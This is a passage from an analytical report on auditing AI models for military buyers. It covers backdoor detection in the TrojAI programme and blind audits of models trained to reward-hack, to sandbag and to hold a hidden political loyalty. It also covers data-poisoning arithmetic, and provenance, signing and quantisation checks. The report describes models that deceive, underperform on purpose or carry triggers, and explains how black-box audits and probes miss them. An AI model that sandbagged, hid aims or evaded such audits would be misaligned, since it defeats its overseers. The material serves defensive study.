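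The perfect score on language models should be treated with more caution because the secret test set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that normally misses three in ten would still find all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). The backdoors were also fairly simple. Each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and a model would often complete the phrase when given only its first word.

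The testers made a later round harder by using backdoored models that answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, with different wording each time. BAIT depends on the hidden response having predictable wording, so its earlier score is little evidence of how well it would detect backdoors like these.

The evidence for BAIT goes beyond the 12 models. Its developers tested it on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for adapted versions of five older methods. Three of the 125 were closed models that the developers had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They did not have the weights of these models, so an auditor with black-box access might be able to use a similar method, as long as the supplier reveals the probability the model assigned to each word.

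### Detectors on unfamiliar models

An auditor will usually meet models unlike those a backdoor detector's developers tuned it on, and the detector may perform much worse on them. In the August 2022 round of object-detection models, which used two model designs and one dataset, a weight-analysis method that compared models with a clean reference scored 0.96. On the more varied object-detection models of the February 2023 round, the same method scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

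The testers also took detectors from three early rounds of image classifiers, which all set the same task, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. A detector from ARM's team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's February 2021 detectors also did well only on their own round. Later detectors from Peraton's team worked better on other rounds than its earlier ones did, so the problem may be partly fixable, but even these were only moderately good on one of the older rounds.

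Some detectors did transfer without adjustment. BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt on a revised set of language models. SRI's detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one game environment and 0.98 in a more varied version of it. The SRI detector measures how strongly each part of the agent's input affects its decisions, so it doesn't depend on a particular trigger.

How reliably a backdoor works also affects detection. To enter the April 2024 language-model round, a backdoor had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Researchers later ran the detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked less often, 12 of which met the researchers' criteria. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, by contrast, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model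 sample is small, but the results are a good reason not to expect an auditor to score 1.00 in practice.

A trigger search can also raise false alarms on clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and the search can report that shortcut as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and say that false alarms were a persistent problem. An auditor shouldn't simply dismiss these findings, because an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

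### One backdoored model in a thousand

False alarms matter more in practice than in TrojAI's tests, where about half the models had backdoors. Suppose a defence ministry scans 1,000 models, only one of which has a backdoor. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would probably find it, but would also flag about 50 clean models.

- Backdoored models flagged: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 on average
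- Clean models flagged: 999 × 0.05 = about 50
- Total flagged: about 51
- Share of flagged models that really have a backdoor: 0.9 ÷ 50.85 = 1.8%

More than 98% of the flagged models are therefore clean. The ministry can't reasonably reject a model or accuse a supplier because of one flag, but it can use the scan to choose which 51 models experts should spend weeks examining.

The result depends heavily on how common backdoors were to begin with:

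| Share of models with a backdoor | Flagged per 1,000 | Flagged models that really have one | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 1.8% | 0.1 on average |
| 1 in 10 | 135 | 67% | 10 |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 475 | 95% | 50 |

The same flag can thus justify different decisions about different models. If the ministry has good reason to think that one in ten models from a particular source, such as a developer in a rival state, has a backdoor, a flag on one of them is strong evidence. But nobody has a reliable figure for how often states plant backdoors in published models, so the ministry would have to guess.

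A second scan could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two scans would both flag about 3.3 models on average, and roughly a quarter of those would have a backdoor. But requiring both scans to flag a model would raise the chance of missing a backdoored one from 10% to 19%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent either, since a natural trojan could trigger false alarms in both scanners.

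In the first example, an unflagged model has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This estimate assumes that backdoors occur at random. An intelligence service, however, can plant one in a model it expects the ministry to use, and can test the backdoored model against published detectors beforehand. TrojAI made its benchmark models public, and several teams released their software, so the 90% detection rate may not hold against a well-prepared opponent.

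### A backdoor in an intrusion detector

Some military models are much easier to check than a downloaded chatbot. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), presented at a military communications conference in May 2026, studies a model that sorts network traffic into harmless and malicious. A backdoor in such a model could let an intruder past a military network's defences. The researchers, led by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, point out that armed forces have little well-labelled data of their own and may have to train on public datasets, which an attacker could have poisoned.

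Researchers planted a backdoor in their own model, using about 1.9 million network traffic records from simulated attacks on a small company. For each record, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the model's decision. They then grouped records with similar contributions and compared each group with the largest, which should represent normal behaviour. If one feature matters far more in a small group than elsewhere, an analyst checks those records for a suspicious pattern.

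Høyheim and colleagues report that their method detected the backdoor, and that they then removed it by deleting particular connections in the model, without retraining it or making it worse on normal traffic. Poisoned records in 1% of the data were enough for the method to work. It also shows the analyst which feature is responsible, so a network specialist can judge whether the pattern makes sense.

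The method needs both the model and data that contains the trigger. A military that trained its own intrusion detector would have that data, whereas a unit that downloaded GLM or gpt-oss would not. The study's model had only about 10,500 weights, and a 20-billion-weight language model is nearly two million times larger. Someone also has to decide whether an odd pattern is a planted backdoor or an innocent bias in the data. The study is promising evidence for small models that a military trains itself, but gives little reason to expect the same success with language models.

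### Removing a backdoor

If an auditor finds a backdoor in an expensive model, the military may prefer to repair the model rather than discard it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success that a repair removed by the fraction of the model's ordinary ability that survived. A repair that cut a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. TrojAI scored clean models only on how much ability they kept.

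The best entry on a leaderboard from the language-model repair round in late 2024 scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is clean. They also cite research in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, so fine-tuning a suspect model may not make it safe.

### What a clean scan is worth

TrojAI fairly strongly supports the view that auditors should have a model's weights. Weight analysis is impossible without them, and most of the trigger searches also relied on them. The weights may also help with monitoring. In 40 of the programme's language models, researchers could usually tell from the internal computations when a backdoor was active, with a median AUC of 0.993. But they already knew the triggers and used them to train their monitor, so this kind of monitoring would be most useful after an auditor has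 found a backdoor.

The objection is that none of this can certify a model as free of backdoors. Høyheim and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that such a guarantee is impossible, and Reese and colleagues accept that a detector can always miss something. They also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because the possible inputs are too numerous and newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. This seems too sweeping given how well BAIT did on fixed phrases, but it is a fair warning about subtler triggers. The programme also did not cover the larger frontier models, reasoning models or agents that militaries now want.

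The objection is right about certification, but scanning is still useful. A scan that finds a working trigger can prove that a model is compromised, and keeping that model off a classified network may justify many scans that find nothing. Scanning also forces attackers to use subtler backdoors, which may be harder to plant or less reliable. Not scanning because the results are uncertain would leave the network open to crude backdoors that current tools can find.

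A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor, so an accurate clearance would list the detectors used, the kinds of trigger they can find, and their error rates on models of similar size and design. The clearance would apply only to the scanned file, since someone could tamper with the model later, and it would not cover hidden aims that need no trigger. For a language model on a Secret network, the error rates might have to be listed as "unknown", which would give the officer who approves the model a good reason to limit what it can do.

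Reese and colleagues similarly recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and continuous monitoring. They also want organisations to have a dedicated testing team or certification body for models in critical systems. Such a body could certify that an auditor had competently carried out a defined set of tests, but not that the model was free of backdoors.

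## Blind audits of models with hidden aims

TrojAI's detectors mostly searched for triggers, but a model can also have a hidden aim that no single phrase sets off. Researchers use blind audits to test how well auditors can find such aims. One team trains a model to behave in an unwanted way and conceal it, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what that behaviour is. The organisers know the right answer, so they can score the auditors and see which kinds of access helped.

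### The case against black-box audits

The argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is older than most of these experiments. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of questions and answers cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Auditors with black-box access also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

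Auditors who have the weights can search for failures more efficiently, retrain a copy to bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show, and study what it represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. Many even-handed answers would be fairly weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be much stronger if auditors could not tell from the model's internal computations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. An army could use the same test to check whether a logistics model's internal computations reveal which ally is asking for supplies.

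Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Auditors who had seen those results could concentrate on what the developer had neglected to test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any type of model, carry less risk of leaks than deeper access, and show how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, since both call for auditors to query the model, and they differ mainly over when querying is enough.

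### Four teams and one model

Many later experiments build on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). In that study, researchers gave a language model a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

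Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly about its aims never revealed them under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's internal computations into features that a person may recognise, and it needs white-box access.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result, but it comes from a single model. That model's hidden aim was about scoring well, which has little in common with loyalty to a foreign state.

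A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. According to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent working alone solved the audit 13% of the time, and pooling findings raised that to 42%. A ministry would therefore learn very little from running such an agent once and getting a clean result.

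### Britain's audit of models that hide their abilities

The UK's AISI set its auditors a harder problem, because some of the models were harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform in tests. A hostile developer might build such a model to hide a dangerous skill from evaluators, or to fail at particular tasks a military needs.

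A red team trained five models. Two hid their abilities in some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. The auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, varied their prompts, and used probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones. The organisers then gave them another 80 person-hours and let them retrain the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

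Black-box methods caused many of the mistakes, because the sandbagging models convincingly resembled weaker ones. The probes did better, correctly flagging one of the sandbagging models, but the harmless models' odd behavior also triggered them, and the team found the results hard to interpret.

Retraining was the most useful method. Every sandbagging model recovered its full performance when the auditors fine-tuned it on one correct answer to a test question, but some harmless models improved too. If a model's score rises from 40% to 70% after one example, it may have been hiding its ability, or it may simply have learned what kind of answer the test requires.

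A military that cares more about performance than blame could use this method without settling which explanation is right, by fine-tuning each model on a worked example of every important task before relying on it. The example has to come from the right task, because training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the models in their experiment may be easier to fix than models that underperform for their own reasons. They had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, so their results do not reliably show how often audits fail.

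### A loyalty that black-box tests missed

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, they behaved normally. The models showed this behaviour in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. It lies between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty, because it needs a particular kind of situation but no fixed phrase.

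The researchers tried five black-box techniques, varying the questions according to how much the auditor knew about what to look for. No technique detected the loyalty in any model unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing what kind of conversation activated the loyalty made no difference. When the auditor knew the politician, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

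A military auditor can at least guess whom a planted loyalty would serve. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and activating condition, though they think even a moderately broad search would cost too much. A defence ministry could probably afford to test a short list, such as ten suspected beneficiaries and 100 conditions. That makes 1,000 combinations, or 20,000 conversations for an automated auditor at 20 conversations per combination.

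The search would fail if the list lacked the right condition, and it could also flag a harmless model. When the automated auditor was given both the politician and the condition, the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. An auditor therefore needs to repeat the test with other politicians and with an untrained version of the model.

Examining the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying each conversation was. In a dataset where one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. In a dataset where one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

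This is promising for small fine-tuning datasets but doesn't scale easily. In the last example, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 harmless conversations, or about 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about two million documents in a training set of 100 million, and investigators would have to separate these from perhaps a few hundred poisoned ones.

### When better tools did not help

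Unlike Lamerton and Roger, Sheshadri and colleagues tested white-box tools. They used 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a supplier would soon stop cooperating with an auditor who made ten accusations against it, nine of them false.

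| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average audit success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group of models, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

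Part of the problem was the investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The tool meant to make models more honest also made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found internal features related to programming competitions, but the investigator didn't make the connection. A human expert or a stronger investigator might have.

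The best black-box tool also required more access than many customers get. A second model wrote varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. A supplier's cloud service may not allow this, but anyone with the weights can do it, so having the weights can help even an auditor who never looks inside the model.

These experiments largely support Casper and colleagues' view that black-box audits are weak. They also support giving auditors training data and permission to retrain the model. The evidence for other white-box tools is mixed, since they helped in Anthropic's first audit but mostly disappointed in AuditBench. An auditor's existing suspicions seem to matter about as much as access, because even a good tool is of little use if nobody knows which result to pursue.

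### Planted aims and a real attacker

Some of these experiments come fairly close to what a hostile state might attempt. Taylor and colleagues say theirs represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. For another blind audit, Anthropic built three models that learned to delete data or make harmful changes to code, mostly when staff used them inside the company. A state could similarly want a model to misbehave only on a defence ministry's network, so auditors would need to reproduce that network's documents, file names and tasks.

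In other ways the experiments were probably too easy. The researchers usually added the hidden aim by fine-tuning a finished model, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves recognisable traces in it. A state that controls the developer could instead shape the model throughout its training. Lamerton and Roger also expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the model's hidden loyalty work more reliably.

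A state would probably choose less conspicuous behaviour too. A tester who saw a model urge a user towards political violence would recognise the problem at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works normally in tests but fails to engage a target with a particular marking. An intelligence assistant that slightly understates a rival's strength would be even harder to catch, because a tester who noticed might take the error for an ordinary mistake.

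But a state without access to the developer has much less control than the researchers had. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public data as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the material will survive filtering and later training. Auditors in a defence ministry could also spend months on an important model. The success rates above are therefore probably too optimistic for a model whose developer answers to a hostile state, and possibly too pessimistic for one whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned text from the internet.

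### Auditing the development process

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box tests alone are inadequate for national security. On their scale, which runs from political bias through backdoors to secret loyalties, bias is the easiest to find because testers can ask repeatedly about sensitive subjects. That is reasonable if the testers choose the right subjects and languages. AuditBench's investigator was not told which to choose, and many of the benchmark's models hid only a bias or a bad habit.

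For everything beyond bias, Banerjee and Aarne want auditors to look at how the model was made, starting with the developer's infrastructure. More than one person should have to approve each change to a dataset. Developers should periodically test their data filters with known malicious samples to confirm that the filters still catch them.

The training data needs its own examination, although filters alone won't make it safe. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker has to publish about 250,000 for that many to get through:

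250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000

At 1,150 tokens (words or word fragments) each, that comes to about 288 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the 100 trillion that a very large model might need. This assumes the developer collects everything the attacker publishes, so a real attacker would need more. Some newer kinds of poisoned data get past a reviewer who knows exactly how the attack works.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and Banerjee and Aarne want automatic black-box and white-box tests on every one. Suppose a model's answers about Taiwan are balanced at the thirtieth checkpoint and slanted at the thirty-first. Auditors could then search only the data the developer used between the two, rather than all of it. The developer would have to keep good records, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a complete record of every training step would require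 enormous storage. Monitoring the model in use would add another layer of defence.

They make four recommendations to the US government:

1. It should organise exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and private security companies try to poison models.
2. NIST should write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.
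3. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where developers, data centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks, including data poisoning.
4. Advanced research agencies such as IARPA should start programmes on detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

The exercises would probably do most to improve audits, because they would test developers' defences against people with a state's skills. Banerjee and Aarne cite a precedent from 1997, when an NSA team attacked military networks with publicly available tools and exposed weaknesses that eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. They propose starting with one or two volunteer companies, and participation could become compulsory for large federal contractors by the third year. The results would be classified and the companies would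 share only anonymised lessons, so an allied military might not learn which developers had done badly.

The other proposals are slower or weaker. Government buyers could ask developers to meet voluntary standards, but developers could refuse. None of the four proposals would give a military the right to see a supplier's training data, and neither does the 2025 defence act.

### What a military buyer can examine

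A military that downloads a model and one that buys access to a closed model lack different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Downloaded open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Unlimited, in any format | Whatever the service and contract allow |
| Weights and internal computations | Yes | Only if the developer agrees |
| Copies to retrain | Yes | Only if the developer agrees |
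| Original training data | Usually no, or only part | The developer has it and must choose to share it |
| Checkpoints and training records | Usually no | The developer has whatever it kept and must choose to share it |

A unit that downloads GLM or gpt-oss can use every tool in AuditBench and try the retraining that worked for AISI. It cannot search the original training data for poison, the most effective method against Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, but it can check any data it uses for its own fine-tuning.

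Buying a closed model could in principle lead to a better audit, since the developer has all the evidence listed in the table. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to share it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could run their tests through a remote connection that returns only the results, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit sites in person. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing.

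Such an arrangement is harder for a military, because its most realistic test questions may be classified and it would not want a supplier's staff to see them. Cleared auditors could examine the training data at the developer's offices with unclassified questions, then run the classified ones on the copy of the model inside the military's network. This would work only if the contract allowed both steps.

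Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit outside access unless the law requires otherwise. A buyer as large as the Pentagon could make access a condition of its contracts, but a smaller ally might have to rely on the Pentagon's audit.

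## Proving that the model in use is the model that was audited

An ally that relies on the Pentagon's audit of a model needs to know that its copy is the same model the Pentagon examined. The Pentagon has the same problem with its own machines, because engineers often convert, retrain and compress a model between testing and deployment. Two of its suppliers, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes the guidance as a shared list of risks, with evaluations and controls, for businesses. Much of the guidance applies equally to a military that runs its own copy of a model.

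### Provenance before behaviour

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports the paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the verifiable record of where a model file came from and what people have done to it. The paper recommends checking it first because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

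Suppose a ministry has two model files, the developer's original and a copy with a planted backdoor, and both give identical answers to 10,000 test questions. Further testing might never show which file has the backdoor, but comparing each file's cryptographic hash with the developer's would identify the altered copy in a few minutes.

Checking a model file's identity before testing its behaviour can keep engineers from spending weeks testing the wrong file. This order doesn't make provenance more important than behaviour, since a genuine file may still contain a backdoor.

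Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. For an assistant that summarises intelligence, these might include obeying instructions hidden in a document, revealing secret training material, inventing facts, encouraging analysts to trust it too much, and favouring one government's view. An armed force would probably have to add other hazards, such as losing the model during an operation.

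NVIDIA has since turned the list into tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December 2026 the company released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that measure a model's weaknesses and can train it further to reduce them. A military that used the tools to train a model further would have to test the model again. NVIDIA also develops the Nemotron models, so it helped write tests that will be used on its own products. However, anyone can inspect the tools' code on GitHub.

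### Duties that pass to the operator

Suppliers of closed models often provide guardrails and security monitoring, while developers often release open-weight models as bare files. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that, once others hold the weights, a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The operator therefore has to filter inputs and outputs, restrict access, limit the rate of requests and arrange human oversight. It also has to watch for new variants of the model, changes at the sites that distribute it, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities.

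According to Defense One (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in 2024 that closed models allowed thorough safety testing before release. Operators of open-weight models now have to do much of that testing themselves. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) warns that many organisations adopt these models for their cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

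Operators may also lose legal protection. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the developer of a self-hosted model may have made no promise to cover claims over harmful or inaccurate output. An army using a downloaded model may get no compensation and, perhaps more important to the army, may have nobody obliged to explain a fault and fix it.

A central team could do most of this work once for the whole force. Someone outside the classified network has to do part of it anyway, because a unit on a sealed network won't see warnings the developer posts online.

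### From download to field computer

Army engineers might want to use an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to summarise reports in a command vehicle with no network connection. The download is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but the vehicle's computer has only 48 gigabytes of memory for the model. The engineers would therefore quantise it to 4 bits per weight, which reduces it to about 35 gigabytes.

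The engineers also convert the file to a format the vehicle's software can read, and they fine-tune the model on army reports. The developer's published fingerprint therefore won't match the file in the vehicle, so the engineers have to connect the two with a record of every step.

| Step | Possible fault | Check | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Somebody has altered the file, or it runs hostile code when opened | Verify the developer's signature; accept only safe file formats | Source, date, signature result and fingerprint |
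| Format conversion | The software drops or misreads part of the model | Give both versions the same inputs and compare their answers | Software version, settings and both fingerprints |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned or poor data; weaker safeguards | Review the data; repeat the tests of ability and security | Fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after; settings; who did the work |
| Quantisation | Lower accuracy; weaker safeguards; new hidden behaviour | Run the full audit on the compressed version | Method, settings, both fingerprints and test results |
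| Installation | The wrong version, or different instructions and filters | Fingerprint everything on the machine; use attestation if the hardware supports it | Machine, versions, installer and date |
| Update | An unapproved or untested change | Repeat the tests; require two people to approve | Reason for the change, both approvals, and the version it replaced |

Each record contains the file's fingerprints before and after a change, so an auditor who opens the vehicle's computer can trace the 35-gigabyte file back to the original download. If a record is missing, the auditor has only the engineers' word that the file before that change became the file after it.

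### Signatures and safe file formats

A fingerprint is only as trustworthy as its source. If the engineers copy it from the download page, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the fingerprint too. In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a major distribution site.

A digital signature reduces this danger. The developer computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. If the engineers got the public key by a separate, trusted route, an intruder would have to steal the private key to make an altered file pass this check. NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NIM packages, which bundle a model with the software to run it, so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deployment.

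A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but not that they examined the model well, or at all. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, similarly warns that fingerprints give evidence of identity and tampering but are "not third-party certification". The developer's signature also stops being useful once the engineers fine-tune the model, so the army needs its own key to sign each later version.

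Many engineers will have to work with an unsigned model. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording its integrity as an open risk, which lets an organisation use the model while showing whoever approves it that its integrity is unverified. The engineers could also download the model from several unconnected sources and compare the fingerprints. This would expose a single altered copy, but not an alteration that an attacker made before the other sources copied the file.

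Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run arbitrary code when somebody loads the file. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and their labels. Loading such a file shouldn't run any code unless the software that reads it has a flaw, but the weights may still contain a backdoor. A download can also include separate scripts, which engineers have to inspect or delete.

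### Attacks on distributed copies

Attackers have hidden malware in model files, according to research by the security company F5 Labs, summarised by Help Net Security. F5 Labs warns against treating a distribution site's scan as a guarantee of safety. Engineers should therefore open a new file on an isolated machine first, even if the site has marked it as clean.

Such attacks use the model to deliver ordinary malware. Altering the model itself is a different threat, and the published evidence for it comes mainly from experiments. ProjectDiscovery, another security company, planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Inside a coding tool, the altered model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The researchers said that almost nothing organisations run today would detect the backdoor. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe have also shown that small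 edits to a public model can plant a lasting backdoor.

These experiments don't show that anyone is distributing such models, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise threats. But a good backdoor is hard to notice, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A signature check is unusually effective here because it exposes any edit made after the developer signed the file, however small, though not edits made earlier. By comparison, the TrojAI detectors needed a great deal of research to find some backdoors some of the time.

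Scanning for backdoors is still worthwhile for that reason. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents research towards a practical scanner, argues for protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment. It adds that innocent failures can also produce backdoor-like behaviour, so engineers need to guard against their own mistakes as well as enemies.

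### Listing what is inside a model

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI system. The vehicle's list would name the original model, the fine-tuning data, the software used to convert, compress and run the weights, the filters, and the model's standing instructions. Each entry would have a version number and a fingerprint. If someone later finds a flaw in one piece of software, the army can search its lists for every vehicle that uses it.

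The list contains only what its author declared, and the author may have left something out. Software can help to compile it but can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a model's code and documents and drafts a description in a standard format. Auditors most need this help when a model has no documentation. According to an AI-generated summary on the company's page, the toolkit's accuracy is 76% on other developers' models but falls to 28% on those without documentation.

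Ancestry is an important entry because a model's brand may not reveal it. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper on Cisco's website, points out that public documentation shows some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models were built from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Others started from NVIDIA's own weights or Meta's Llama. A Pentagon unit that chose Nemotron to avoid Chinese models would need to check which release it had.

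When the documents are missing or doubtful, auditors can look for similarities that suggest two models share an ancestor. *Models Don't Have Passports* tests two methods, one comparing models' weights and the other their behaviour, to see whether ancestry remains detectable after further training. Developers can also mark their weights so that altered copies remain identifiable, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Strong similarity is good evidence of shared ancestry, but heavy retraining might hide the connection, so weak similarity doesn't rule it out.

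*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scores an organisation's records from 0 to 3:

| Score | Provenance | Bill of materials | Control of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untracked | None | Versions can change freely |
| 1 | Stated | Compiled by hand | Some versions fixed |
| 2 | Documented | Compiled automatically | Fixed but not verified |
| 3 | Cryptographically signed | Compiled automatically and signed | Fixed and verified |

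The scale is useful for comparing many systems, but its provenance column combines signing and documentation, which an auditor should score separately. Read literally, the scale would give a 3 to a signed model whose developer published nothing about its training data, and a 2 to a thoroughly documented model without a signature.

### Testing the compressed version

Quantisation changes almost every weight. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. If the available values in one part of the model are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.268 becomes 0.3. Each error is small, but the model has 70 billion weights, and nobody can predict from the rounding alone which answers will change.

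Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing, fine-tuning or merging models can weaken their safeguards without hurting their performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can hide behaviour in a model so that it appears only after quantisation. The 35-gigabyte version could therefore fail an audit that the 140-gigabyte version passed. The engineers need to test the compressed version with the instructions and filters it will use in the vehicle.

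They should also compare the original and compressed models' answers to each question, not just their average scores. Suppose the original answers 1,800 of 2,000 questions correctly and the compressed version answers 1,780. Accuracy has fallen only from 90% to 89%, but the compressed version may have got 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 40 right that the original got wrong. If most of those 60 concern the same type of minefield report, the compressed version is unsafe to use on those reports.

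Running the full audit of 10,000 questions in the vehicle would take about 83 hours at 30 seconds per answer. The engineers could instead run it on several faster machines in a laboratory, using the file that will go into the vehicle, and then repeat 200 of the questions on the vehicle's own computer in under two hours. The short test would catch faults caused by the vehicle's hardware or software, unless they were rare.

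The engineers should also keep a trusted reference copy of the signed original, and of each later version they approved, on storage that nobody can overwrite. If the vehicle's model starts giving odd answers, they can run the same questions through the reference copy to see whether compression caused the fault. Some compression methods produce exactly the same file every time, so a second engineer who repeats the compression with the same software and settings should get the same fingerprint. A match is strong evidence that nobody made another change during the process.

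Tests of the original model can't predict every effect of later changes. UK AISI notes that sending inputs to an open-weight model and reading its outputs doesn't let auditors assess the risks of modifying it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for evaluations in which testers tamper with the model. Before committing to a model, an army could do a modest version of this by fine-tuning and compressing a copy.

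### Attestation on the machine

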